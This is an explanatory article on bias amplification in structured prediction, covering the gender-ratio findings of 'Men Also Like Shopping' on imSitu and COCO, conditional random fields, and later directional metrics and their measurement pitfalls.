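# Bias amplification in structured prediction: why a trained model can exaggerate the gender ratios in its training data

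## What does it mean for a model to amplify bias?

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to strengthen an association already present in its training data. Suppose that 66 of every 100 training photographs of people cooking show a woman. If the trained model labels the person as a woman in 84 of 100 new photographs of the same kind, it has amplified the bias by 18 percentage points.

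These proportions come from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the term in this sense. The same result is reported in several forms that can look like different findings. The paper's abstract gives women's lead over men, which grows from about 33 percentage points in the data to 68 in the predictions. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) gives the result as odds, with women twice as likely as men to be the cook in the data and five times as likely in the predictions.

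A model that labelled 66 of the new photographs as women would reproduce the skew without enlarging it, and one that labelled 55 would shrink it. Amplification is measured against the training data, however skewed that data is. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), explains that the concept does not depend on any prior notion of parity between groups, and that removing amplification only brings a model's bias back down to the level of its training set. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) defines the effect in much the same way, as a model making certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training statistics would suggest.

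Amplification always involves mistakes. If the 100 new photographs contain 66 women and 34 men, and the model recognises every woman, it can report 84 women only by labelling 18 of the 34 men as women. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) note in *Directional Bias Amplification* that a perfectly accurate model therefore has zero amplification. But a model with zero amplification can still be inaccurate. If it mistakes ten women for men and ten men for women, it still reports 66 women, though a fifth of its labels are wrong. A model that must also recognise the activity can distort the ratio by getting the activity wrong. If it labels a man at a stove as "cleaning", he is not counted as a cook.

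The definition has since travelled well beyond photographs. *BRIDGE the Gap*, a paper on the automated scoring of work by students who are still learning English, compares the rates at which these students and others receive high scores. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) takes the gap between the two groups in the model's scores and subtracts the gap in the labelled data:

$$\text{BiasAmp} = \Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{data}}$$

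A positive result means the model has widened the gap between the groups. If the gap is 10 points in the data and 15 points in the predictions, the amplification is 5 points.

### Structured prediction

The cooking photographs belong to imSitu, a data set of more than 125,000 images that Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016) introduced in *Situation Recognition*. Each image is labeled with one of about 500 activities and a set of roles specific to that activity. For one cooking image, the agent is a woman, the food is a vegetable, the container is a pan, the heat source is an oven, the tool is a spoon and the place is a kitchen. A model has to predict the activity and fill in the roles from the pixels alone. It predicts gender only through the noun it chooses for the agent role.

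Structured prediction means predicting several linked outputs like these together. Separate classifiers that treat each output as independent cannot use the links between them. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) gives the example of a program that finds names in text. "New York" is a location, but in "New York Times" the same two words are part of an organisation's name, so the right label for one word depends on the labels of its neighbours.

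Linked outputs can combine in too many ways for any training set to cover. Nearly anything can be the object that a person carries, for example. Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *Commonly Uncommon*, found that 35% of the images in imSitu's development set, which researchers use to check a model while building it, involve at least one pairing of role and noun that occurs fewer than ten times in training. A model that learned each full description as a single unit would have very few examples to learn from, so it is more practical to score the parts and then combine the scores.

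### How a conditional random field chooses an answer

A conditional random field (CRF) does this. It gives one score to the activity and one to each noun in its role, adds them up, and turns the total into a probability. For an image $i$ and a candidate description $y$, made up of an activity $v$ and pairs of a role $e$ and a noun $n$, the calculation is

$$f(y,i) = s(v,i) + \sum_{(e,n)} s(v,e,n,i), \qquad p(y \mid i) = \frac{\exp f(y,i)}{\sum_{y'} \exp f(y',i)}$$

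The exponential makes every total positive, and the division makes the probabilities of all candidate descriptions add up to 1. Some accounts of CRFs, including Sutton and McCallum's, use a product of factors instead of a sum of scores. The two forms are equivalent because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum.

An example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose that for some image, the activity "cooking" scores 2.0, the agent "woman" scores 1.1 and "man" 0.4, the tool "spatula" scores 1.5 and "ladle" 0, and there are no other candidates.

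| Description | Sum of scores | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooking, woman, spatula | 4.6 | 99.5 | 55% |
| cooking, man, spatula | 3.9 | 49.4 | 27% |
| cooking, woman, ladle | 3.1 | 22.2 | 12% |
| cooking, man, ladle | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6% |

The last column is the posterior distribution, the probabilities that the model assigns to all possible outputs for one input. The top prediction is the single output with the highest score, here a woman cooking with a spatula. The posterior gives men a third of the probability (27% plus 6%), but the top prediction doesn't reflect this. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) observe in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* that a model that scores "woman cooking" and "man cooking" almost equally still has to pick one, which can skew a ratio even without any other error.

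The scores themselves come from a neural network. In the CRF that Zhao and colleagues used, the network turns the image into a list of numerical features, and each part of a description has its own set of weights for those features plus a constant:

$$s = w^{\top} f_i + b$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every image, so it can encode how common a combination was in training, regardless of what a particular photograph shows. If "cooking, agent: woman" was twice as frequent as "cooking, agent: man", the model can encode part of that difference in the two combinations' constants.

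### Why linked outputs help when the evidence is weak

A classifier that looks only for spatulas would probably miss one that appears in a photograph as a few blurred pixels, half hidden behind a hand. A model that has recognised cooking from the stove and the pan can guess that the object is a spatula, because spatulas are common cooking tools. Zhao and colleagues use this example to explain the appeal of structured prediction for judgments with "weak visual support".

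Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi compared their CRF with separate classifiers for objects and activities, built on the same kind of neural network and the same images. On the test set, the CRF's first guess at an object was right 72.7% of the time, against 64.1% for the separate object classifier. For activities, accuracy improved only from 31.1% to 32.3%. Knowing the activity evidently helps in naming the objects much more than knowing the objects helps in naming the activity.

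The CRF predicts the agent as well as the tool. The term that links cooking to women has the same form as the term that links cooking to spatulas, and the formula doesn't distinguish useful context from stereotypes. When the cook has their back to the camera or stands at the edge of the frame, the activity can determine the predicted gender just as it determines the predicted tool. The correlations that make structured prediction accurate therefore include social ones, and Zhao and colleagues set out to measure this risk.

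### Attributes, ratios and base rates

Researchers usually describe such an association as a link between a protected attribute $A$ and a task label $T$. The protected attribute is a group characteristic, such as gender or race. The task label is what the model is meant to recognise, such as an activity or an object. In the running example, $A$ is the cook's gender and $T$ is cooking.

The people in images have seldom stated their own value of $A$. Zhao and colleagues used a binary of man and woman as perceived by annotators, and acknowledged that a system in real use would need a finer analysis. Dehdashtian and colleagues make the wider point that most demographic labels in computer vision are proxies based on the labeller's judgment. A figure such as 66% women therefore depends on annotators' perceptions as well as on the photographs.

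The training ratio is the share of training examples with a given label that belong to one group. For women and cooking it is

$$\frac{\text{cooking images with a woman}}{\text{cooking images with a woman} + \text{cooking images with a man}}$$

which comes to 0.66. The predicted ratio is the same fraction, with the model's outputs on unseen images in place of the annotators' labels, and comes to 0.84.

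A training ratio should be read against the base rate, which is how common a group or label is in the whole data set. If half of the people in a data set are women, then 66% women among the cooks means that women are overrepresented there. But if 80% of the people are women, the same 66% means that women are underrepresented among the cooks, and a model that raised the figure to 84% would weaken the association between gender and cooking.

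### Calibration

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. In the standard example, given in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), 80% of the cases to which a model assigns a probability of 0.8 for some label should have that label. If the CRF in the table were calibrated, then among images to which it gave a 67% probability of showing a woman, about 67% would show one.

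Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compares an older five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on the same image-recognition task. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer one was far more confident than its accuracy justified. Overconfidence matters for bias amplification because it can skew a model's posterior distribution, separately from the skew caused by keeping only the top prediction.

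The same literature also uses "calibration" more loosely. Zhao and colleagues use the word for their correction method, which adjusts predictions until the gender ratios come close to those of the training set. Wang and Russakovsky describe a gender classifier as well calibrated when its decision threshold makes it predict "man" as often as men occur in the data. Neither adjustment guarantees that outcomes given a probability of 0.8 occur 80% of the time.

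### The assumption behind the comparison

The 66% is the share of women in the training labels, and the 84% is their share in the model's predictions for other images. Nobody has counted the women actually in those other images, so Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that the evaluation images come from the same distribution as the training images. Wang and Russakovsky point out that this assumption lets researchers measure amplification without true labels for the test set.

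The measurement is unreliable if the new photographs have a different gender ratio from the training set. If they had actually contained 84 women, a perfect model would have predicted 84, and the comparison would have shown 18 points of amplification where there was none. Conversely, the comparison can miss real amplification if the test set contains a smaller share of women than the training set.

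For imSitu the assumption is reasonable, because the same team gathered the training, development and test images as one collection, using the same procedure. Random samples still differ by chance, however. The development set has 25,200 images for 504 activities, or about 50 for each. If the true share of women among cooks is 66%, the share in a random sample of 50 will typically be off by around 7 points. An excess of a few points for a single activity is therefore weak evidence of amplification. The 18-point excess for cooking is more than chance would usually produce, but cooking is an example picked from 212 activities, so the average over all of them, which Zhao and colleagues also report, deserves more weight.

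The assumption is weakest once a model is deployed. The photographs people upload to a service may look nothing like the training images, and then the training ratio can't be used to judge what the right answer would have been.

### Other uses of the term

"Bias amplification" has at least three other published meanings. Leino and colleagues use it for a classifier that predicts a class more often than the class occurs, with no group involved. If 75% of cases are positive and the classifier labels 90% positive, the amplification is 0.15. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use it when one model trained on two groups together has a wider gap in error between them than separate models trained on each group. The term has an unrelated meaning in causal statistics, where Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger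 Effect Estimates*, analyses how adjusting for a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment can make an estimate of the treatment's effect more distorted when a hidden common cause already distorts it.

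## What did the first experiments on gender ratios find?

Jieyu Zhao, then a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, was testing a model that labels images from the web when she noticed that it kept associating kitchens with women, even when the photographs showed men. According to the South China Morning Post's *Sexist and racist AI can result in wrongful arrests, fewer job opportunities*, she suspected that social bias played a part and investigated with several colleagues. *Men Also Like Shopping*, the paper that presented their findings, won the award for best long paper at EMNLP 2017, a major conference on natural language processing. Shopping is one of the activities associated with women in their training photographs.

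They hypothesized that popular image collections have skewed gender ratios and that models trained on them skew the ratios further. They tested both hypotheses on two tasks. In the first, a model names the activity in a photograph and fills in its roles, as in the cooking example. In the second, called multilabel classification, a model lists the objects in a photograph and gives the gender of the person in it.

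### The two data sets

The first task uses imSitu. Many of its 504 activities, such as wagging, seldom have a human agent, so Zhao and colleagues removed these, leaving 212 activities and about 60,000 of the original 125,000 images. They inferred gender from the noun in the agent role. An image counts towards an activity's gender ratio only if that noun indicates a man or a woman, so images with a noun such as "person" don't count.

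The second task uses COCO, Microsoft's collection of images of everyday scenes, which researchers commonly use to test object detection. COCO labels 80 types of object but doesn't distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues inferred gender from the five captions people had written for each image. They labeled an image "man" or "woman" if any caption mentioned one, and removed it if the captions mentioned both. They also dropped objects that appeared fewer than 100 times with a man or a woman in the training set. This left 66 objects and about 25,000 images.

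For example, a photograph of a woman near a pizza in a kitchen gets the labels "woman", "pizza" and "fridge", but not "zebra" or "car". Removing images whose captions mention both genders makes the counting simple, but it limits the results to photographs whose captions mention only one.

### The two models

For imSitu, Zhao and colleagues used the CRF that the dataset's creators had released with it. According to *Recurrent Models for Situation Recognition* (2017), this model needs 504 scores for the activities and 121,381 for the valid combinations of activity, role and noun. The training set has only 75,702 images.

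For COCO, they built a similar CRF around the person's gender. For an image $i$, a gender $g$ and a set of objects $y$, it can be written as

$$p(g,y \mid i) \propto \exp\Big(s(g,i) + \sum_{c \in y} s(g,c,i)\Big)$$

The first term scores the gender alone. The second adds a score for each object $c$ that the model predicts is present, and this score depends on both the gender and the image. The formula has no term for pairs of objects, so a fork can affect the prediction for a spoon only through the person's gender.

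An object in a picture can change the gender a model predicts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the person is hard to make out, and the model scores "man" at 0.5 and "woman" at 0.2. On these scores alone, it would predict "man". But the picture also contains a fork, and because forks appeared relatively often with women in training, the model scores "fork with a woman" at 0.9 and "fork with a man" at 0.3. Adding the scores gives 1.1 for a woman with a fork and 0.8 for a man with a fork, so the model predicts a woman.

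The predicted gender can also affect which object the model predicts. If the model is confident that the person is a woman but uncertain about a blurred piece of metal, the same scores make it more likely to label the metal a fork.

### The bias score

To measure the skew in either data set, Zhao and colleagues defined a bias score. For a task label $o$, such as an activity or object, and a group $g$, it is

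$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} c(o,g')}$$

Here $c(o,g)$ is the number of times label $o$ and group $g$ occur together, and $G$ is the set of groups. The formula gives the training ratio when applied to the training labels and the predicted ratio when applied to the model's outputs.

A label counts as biased towards a group if the score is above $1/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of groups. For two genders the threshold is 0.5.

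For cooking, the figures are as follows.

| | Training data | Predictions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share | 66% | 84% | +18 points |
| Men's share | 33% | 16% | −17 points |
| Gap between the shares | 33 points | 68 points | +35 points |

The training shares add up to 99% because of rounding. In their talk slides, Zhao and colleagues give men's share as one third in the training data and one sixth in the model's predictions.

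The gap between women's and men's shares grows about twice as much as women's share does, because every point that women gain is a point that men lose. The paper's abstract gives the gaps, but its wording, "over 33% more likely to involve females than males", makes the training figure sound like a relative likelihood. By that measure, women are 100% more likely than men to be the cook in the training data.

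The original shares of 66% and 84% are the safest figures to use, because "33% more likely" and "68% more likely" imply different shares when taken literally. The first would mean 133 women for every 100 men, or a share of 57%, and the second would mean a share of 63%, so the amplification would be about 6 points instead of 18. A University of Virginia news article repeats both figures in this literal form, and the South China Morning Post writes of 33 per cent more women than men. Even Jia and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, describe the training set as having 30% more images of women cooking than of men cooking, and put the disparity in the predictions at around 70%.

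### From one activity to an average

Zhao and colleagues also averaged the change over all activities or objects:

$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g} \; \sum_{o:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \big[\tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\big]$$

$O$ is the set of task labels, $b^*$ is the training ratio and $\tilde{b}$ is the predicted ratio. With two genders, each activity is counted once in the sum, for the gender that had the majority in training. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. An activity with 60% men in training and 54% in the predictions would contribute −0.06, and the mean of the two would be 0.06. The mean can therefore be positive even if the model weakened the bias in many activities.

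### The skew in the training data

Both collections lean towards men. In imSitu, 64.6% of activities have more male than female agents, and these activities have an average score of 0.707, or about 2.4 men for every woman. Nearly half of all activities (46.95%) score at least 0.7 for one gender. Driving, shooting and coaching lean heavily towards men, while shopping, microwaving and washing lean towards women.

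In COCO, 86.6% of objects appear more often with men than with women, with a lower average score of 0.65. The score for men is at least 0.7 for 37.9% of objects. Tennis rackets, snowboards and boats tend to appear with men, while knives, forks and spoons are more associated with women.

These tallies partly reflect how many men the collections contain. Wang and Russakovsky found about 2.5 times as many men as women in the COCO images, so an object with no link to gender would score about 0.71 for men and count as biased towards them. The average of 0.65 is below this level. The imbalance is milder in imSitu. In the subsets that *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) used for later tests, 40.7% of the imSitu examples had a female label, compared with 30.9% in COCO. The metric ignores this base rate, which is one of several flaws that later researchers tried to fix.

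### What the models did to the ratios

Zhao and colleagues did their main analysis on the development sets and then repeated the overall measurement on the test sets. "Strongly skewed" in the table means a training ratio above 0.7 for either gender.

| | imSitu activities | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification, development set | 0.050 | 0.036 or 0.032 |
| Share of labels amplified | 45.75% | 65.67% |
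| Mean for strongly skewed labels | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| Mean amplification, test set | 0.042 | 0.040 |

The paper gives two values for COCO's mean amplification on the development set, 0.036 in the text and 0.032 in the results table, and doesn't explain the difference. With either value, the average amplification in both tasks is about 3 to 5 percentage points.

Some retellings also get these averages wrong. *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (2018) reports that 47.5% of verbs had a mean amplification of 0.05%. The correct share of verbs is 45.75%, and the correct mean is 0.050, which is 5 percentage points, a hundred times the reported figure. In the original paper, 47.5% is the amount by which the correction method reduced amplification in COCO.

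Individual activities changed far more than the average. Women's share of "serving" rose by 28 points, from 59.8% in the training data to 87.8% in the model's predictions, while men's share of "tuning" rose from 87.8% to 100%. In COCO, the model strengthened the association of knives, forks and spoons with women, and it raised men's share for keyboards and computer mice by more than 10 points each.

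Cooking, serving and tuning are extreme cases. Their average amplification is 19.4 points, almost four times the mean for all imSitu activities. But a large amplification can be based on few images. If the development set has about 50 photographs of people tuning something, only about six of them show women.

Amplification was above average for strongly skewed labels, even though they had less room for it. An activity that is 90% male can gain at most 10 percentage points, while one that is 55% male can gain 45. Zhao and colleagues concluded that amplification is related to the size of the initial bias. "Serving" is an exception, since it started close to balance but moved further than the other two examples.

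### Fewer than half of the activities

The imSitu model amplified the bias for only a minority of activities, 97 out of 212 (45.75%). For the rest, the gender ratio stayed the same or moved away from the training majority. The mean amplification was still 5 points because the increases outweighed the decreases. To produce that mean, the bias in the 97 activities must have grown by at least 11 points on average.

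However, the slides for the talk give different shares of amplified labels, 69% for imSitu and 73% for COCO, with almost the same means as in the paper. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy in either document. If the slides are right, most activities were amplified, and the average gain among them could have been as low as about 7 points.

Another count suggests that the model also moved many ratios in the opposite direction. In the development set, the predicted ratio differed from the training ratio by more than 5 points, in either direction, for 154 of the 212 activities. If only 97 activities were amplified, at least 57 must have shifted by more than 5 points against the training majority. If 69% were amplified, as the slides report, that minimum falls to about eight. The model evidently distorted gender ratios in general, and tended to favour the group already in the majority.

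### How far the results can be trusted

The paper reports no error bars, but a rough calculation suggests that the chance selection of photographs for the development set can't explain the imSitu mean of 5 points. The sampling error is around 7 points for a single activity, but it mostly cancels out over 212 activities, leaving an uncertainty of about half a point in the average. The mean is about ten times that, and the test set, which contains different photographs, gave a similar 4.2.

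The size of the effect is less certain, because it can change when researchers train the model again. Jia and colleagues followed the same set-up on imSitu and measured a mean amplification of 0.097 in the top predictions, about twice the original figure, although their model was almost as accurate as the original. Wang and Russakovsky found that random choices at the start of training have little effect on a model's accuracy but appear to have more effect on its fairness. They recommend reporting confidence intervals over several training runs. Zhao and colleagues give one figure per model, so the "5 points" is best read as indicating the direction and rough scale of the effect.

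The models were also inaccurate. The imSitu CRF got both the activity and the noun for a role right in about 24% of cases. Such frequent errors, about activities as well as gender, create many opportunities for amplification.

The results cover only perceived, binary gender. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same method would work for racial or ethnic groups, but they didn't test this. With more than two groups, the threshold of $1/|G|$ is lower, and a label can count as biased towards several groups at once.

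The experiments also did not establish that structured prediction causes the amplification. The two models use different neural networks and different photographs, but both are CRFs that score gender jointly with the task label. Zhao and colleagues did not measure amplification in a model that predicts gender and activity separately, so we can't tell from their results how much of it comes from predicting the two together. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether other kinds of predictor would amplify bias more or less.

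## How can amplification be measured without misleading results?

The bias score that Zhao and colleagues used in 2017 ignores base rates. Wang and Russakovsky showed that this can reverse the sign of a result, making a model that exaggerates an association appear to weaken it. They also found that the metric overlooks some groups and does not separate errors about gender from errors about objects. They proposed a directional metric to correct all three faults.

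### Three faults in the 2017 metric

A small example, adapted from Wang and Russakovsky, shows how unequal groups make measurements of amplification misleading. They use two unnamed groups and one unnamed label. Here the groups are men and women, and the label is cooking.

| | Cooking | Not cooking | Share who are cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 67% |

A woman in this data set is twice as likely as a man to be cooking, so the data associate cooking with women. But 30 of the 50 cooks are men. The 2017 metric classifies cooking as biased towards men because their 60% share is above its threshold of 50%.

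Now suppose a model exaggerates the true association as far as it can, by labelling every woman as cooking and no man as cooking. Men's share of the predicted cooks falls from 30 in 50 to 0 in 30, and the metric gives

$$\frac{0}{30} - \frac{30}{50} = -0.6$$

A negative score is supposed to mean that the model weakened the bias, yet this model has amplified it to the limit.

With two groups, the metric associates a label with the wrong group whenever a group's share of that label lies between 50% and its share of the whole data set. In COCO, this affects any object for which men make up between 50% and about 71% of the people pictured. For example, men make up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the metric treats ovens as associated with men. If gender and ovens were unrelated, 1.29% of all images would show a man with an oven, but only 1.03% do. The model trained on these images lowered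 men's share by 10 points. The metric counts this as a reduction in bias, even though the model strengthened the link between ovens and women.

The metric also counts only the groups that are overrepresented for a label. Suppose the label applies to 40 of the 50 people in group 1, 10 of the 50 in group 2 and 20 of the 30 in group 3. Only group 1 has more than a third of the labelled people, so only group 1 affects the score. Now suppose a model labels group 1 correctly but gives the label to nobody in group 2 and everybody in group 3. It has exaggerated two associations, but its score is zero because it still predicts the label 70 times, 40 of them for group 1, as in the data.

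Even with two groups, models that make the same number of errors strengthening the same association can get different scores. If the data contain only groups 1 and 2, a model that wrongly removes the label from the 10 people in group 2 scores 0.2, while one that wrongly adds it to the 10 unlabelled people in group 1 scores 0.033.

The remaining fault is that the metric compares predicted genders with predicted objects and ignores the true labels of the test images, so it cannot show which prediction causes the amplification. For example, men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the true labels and traced the amplification to the gender predictor. When an image really contained a keyboard, the model labelled the person as a man 78% of the time, compared with a true figure of 70%.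 It reported keyboards in only 0.20% of the images of men, although they appear in 0.32%, so it was not adding keyboards to pictures of men, as the rise to 83% might suggest. Changing the object detector would therefore have been the wrong remedy.

The 70% is itself close to men's share of the whole data set, so the training data barely associate keyboards with men at all.

### The directional metric

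The directional metric gives two scores. A→T amplification is the extent to which a person's group shifts the predicted task label, and T→A amplification is the extent to which the task label shifts the predicted group. The formula is the same for both:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A},\, t \in \mathcal{T}} \big[\, y_{at}\Delta_{at} + (1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at}) \,\big]$$

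$$y_{at} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(A_a=1, T_t=1) > P(A_a=1)\,P(T_t=1) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\Delta_{at} = \begin{cases} P(\hat{T}_t=1 \mid A_a=1) - P(T_t=1 \mid A_a=1) & \text{for } A \rightarrow T \\ P(\hat{A}_a=1 \mid T_t=1) - P(A_a=1 \mid T_t=1) & \text{for } T \rightarrow A \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of task labels, with sizes $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{T}|$. $A_a=1$ means the person belongs to group $a$, and $T_t=1$ means label $t$ applies. A hat marks a prediction. $\Delta_{at}$ is the difference between the model's rate and the true rate.

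The term $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, and it determines which changes count as amplification. If women and cooking are positively associated in the data, a rise in the share of women labelled as cooking counts as amplification. Men are then negatively associated with cooking, so a fall in the share of men labelled as cooking also counts.

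Suppose a less extreme model labels the same 120 photographs. It labels 27 of the 90 men and 24 of the 30 women as cooking. Of the 50 people who really are cooking, it labels 25 as men and 25 as women.

| Direction | Group | True rate | Model's rate | Δ | y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→T | Men | 30/90 = 0.333 | 27/90 = 0.300 | −0.033 | 0 | +0.033 |
| A→T | Women | 20/30 = 0.667 | 24/30 = 0.800 | +0.133 | 1 | +0.133 |
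| T→A | Men | 30/50 = 0.600 | 25/50 = 0.500 | −0.100 | 0 | +0.100 |
| T→A | Women | 20/50 = 0.400 | 25/50 = 0.500 | +0.100 | 1 | +0.100 |

With two groups and one label, each score is the average of two contributions. A→T amplification is 0.083 and T→A amplification is 0.100.

The extreme model that scored −0.6 on the old metric has an A→T score of 0.333. Its T→A score is zero, because it labels everyone's gender correctly. The three-group model that previously scored zero now scores 0.178 for A→T. The two models that each made ten errors now both score 0.1.

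Like the 2017 metric, this one measures only the net effect of a model's errors. *BRIDGE the Gap* separates the errors behind A→T amplification in automated scoring. It arises when the model gives other students more undeserved high scores than it gives English learners, and wrongly denies high scores to more of the English learners.

An arrow shows which true label the calculation holds fixed when measuring the predictions for the other label. Wang and Russakovsky note that they do not intend the arrows as claims of causation.

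In practice, only $y_{at}$ comes from the training set. Both rates in $\Delta_{at}$ come from the test set, so researchers need true labels for the test images, but an unusual gender ratio in the test set no longer shows up as amplification by itself.

The metric also works with more than two groups. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, used it with three categories: male, female and neutral.

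But comparing rates is not always the right way to define bias. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of 200 men and 100 women who apply for a job, of whom 50 men and 25 women get it. The directional metric shows no association, because a quarter of each group succeeded. Tokas and colleagues propose a rival metric based on how well a classifier can predict one label from another, but they consider the directional metric's result appropriate for hiring. For the labels "indoors" and "outdoors", they would call the data unbiased only if all four combinations of gender and place were equally common.

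### Hiding the people in the photographs

Wang and Russakovsky tested whether the metric separates the two directions by covering the people in COCO images, first with a noisy mask and then with a full one. Hiding the person should reduce gender's influence on which objects the model predicts. It should also increase the objects' influence on the model's gender predictions, because the model must then rely on the surroundings.

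VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, was trained to predict gender and the same 66 objects as in the 2017 study. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original images | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 metric | .0101 ± .0040 | .0141 ± .0080 | .0193 ± .0055 |
| A→T | .0009 ± .0017 | −.0042 ± .0014 | −.0051 ± .0019 |
| T→A | .0267 ± .0127 | .0425 ± .0089 | .0491 ± .0092 |

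Both directional scores moved as expected when people were hidden. A→T amplification fell, which is an improvement for a system that only needs to recognise objects. The 2017 metric nearly doubled, so anyone relying on it alone would wrongly conclude that hiding people made amplification worse for such a system. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few systems have a good reason to predict gender, and a system that doesn't predict it has no T→A amplification.

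The confidence intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap in every row of the table, so the experiment doesn't show that a full mask has a larger effect than a noisy one. The rise in T→A between the original and fully masked images is only just larger than the intervals.

Other experiments support the general pattern. Tokas and colleagues repeated the masking on a subset of COCO with two networks, a vision transformer and VGG16, and estimated the share of each gender prediction that depended on pixels outside the person. For the vision transformer, this share rose from 38% to 52% as they hid more of the person, and the T→A score rose steadily from −.023 to .060. The 2017 metric stayed close to zero until they masked the whole box around the person. For VGG16, T→A also rose steadily, but by less, from .003 to .014. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner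 (2025) found a similar rise for gender in a captioning model, from .004 to .011.

In the other direction, *Men Also Do Laundry* reports that A→T amplification in COCO is greater when the person takes up more of the image, with a correlation of 0.89. This fits the idea that gender influences object predictions more when the person is clearly visible.

### Why one average is not enough

The averages in the masking experiment hide large differences between objects. With a full mask, T→A amplification rose from 1.6 to 31.2 percentage points for keyboards and from 2.4 to 20.0 for cats. For spoons, it fell from −2.9 to −15.3. The overall average of 4.9 points describes none of these objects well. A model could even average zero if large positive and negative scores cancelled out. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend reporting results for each pair of group and label as well as the average.

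They also warn against comparing the A→T and T→A scores to decide which kind of amplification is stronger, because the two scores are based on very different rates. In COCO, only 0.32% of the images of men contain a keyboard, while 70% of the images with a keyboard show a man. Even missing every keyboard would lower the first rate by only 0.32 percentage points, whereas a modest number of gender errors can shift the second by many points. In the masking experiment, T→A is larger than A→T throughout, but this doesn't establish that objects influence gender predictions more than gender influences object predictions.

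Scores from different data sets are not comparable. The metric is suitable for comparing models' scores in the same direction on the same data set, such as those of a network before and after a change to its training.

### Variation between training runs

Comparing models also requires more than one training run. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image-recognition network (ResNet18, AlexNet and VGG16) five times each on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The networks predicted whether a person was young or had a big nose, and gender was the protected attribute. Since the networks did not predict gender, only A→T amplification applied.

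The three networks ranked consistently by accuracy, but their confidence intervals for A→T amplification overlapped, so the experiment could not show which network amplified bias least. If each network had been run only once, chance could easily have produced an amplification ranking that looked meaningful.

Error bars can also make a finding more convincing by showing that a difference is large compared with the variation between runs. Wang and Russakovsky found such differences in amplification when they varied how far the majority combinations, such as young women, outnumbered the minority ones, such as young men.

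Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers from three leading conferences and found that 25 reported at least one fairness result without error bars. They chose the papers by searching for "fair", "fairness" or "bias" and taking the most relevant results, so the figure only roughly indicates practice at the time.

The variation probably arises because training rewards accuracy, and many versions of a model can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Nothing in ordinary training favours the version with the least amplification. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times under each of several conditions to find the source of the differences. Changing only the order of the training examples produced about as much variation in fairness as changing both the order and the starting weights.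 Changing only the starting weights produced much less. Predictions for underrepresented groups were the least stable.

Ganesh and colleagues measured differences in error rates between groups, not bias amplification, but both kinds of score depend on the same unstable predictions. Fairness varied about as much between successive passes through the data in one run as between runs, so they suggest estimating the variation from a single run, which takes less computation than repeated training.

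Error bars can mislead if they cover only one source of uncertainty. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the test set to show how much a score depends on the examples in it. It doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model were trained again. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared bootstrap uncertainty with the variation between training runs. They trained a speech-recognition model with six random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the bootstrap interval was 1.76 percentage points wide, while the results of the six runs spanned 4.68 points.

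The usual accuracy check did not reveal this, because the error rates of the six runs differed by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data. More varied training data reduced the differences between runs but did not remove them.

No fixed number of runs is always enough. Ginjala and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.5 in one measure of the gap between groups would take five runs for ethnic groups and 94 for accents, though they describe such figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

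*Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the same model got very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices. Someone who wanted a favourable result could make the choices that produced it.

### Combinations of labels

The directional metric considers one task label at a time, but 78.8% of COCO images have more than one. In imSitu, the activity "unloading" and the location "indoors" are each more common with men, but the people unloading things indoors are mostly women. The men tend to be unloading packages outdoors, while the women are unloading laundry or dishes inside. A model can learn to associate the combination with women even though each label separately is more common with men.

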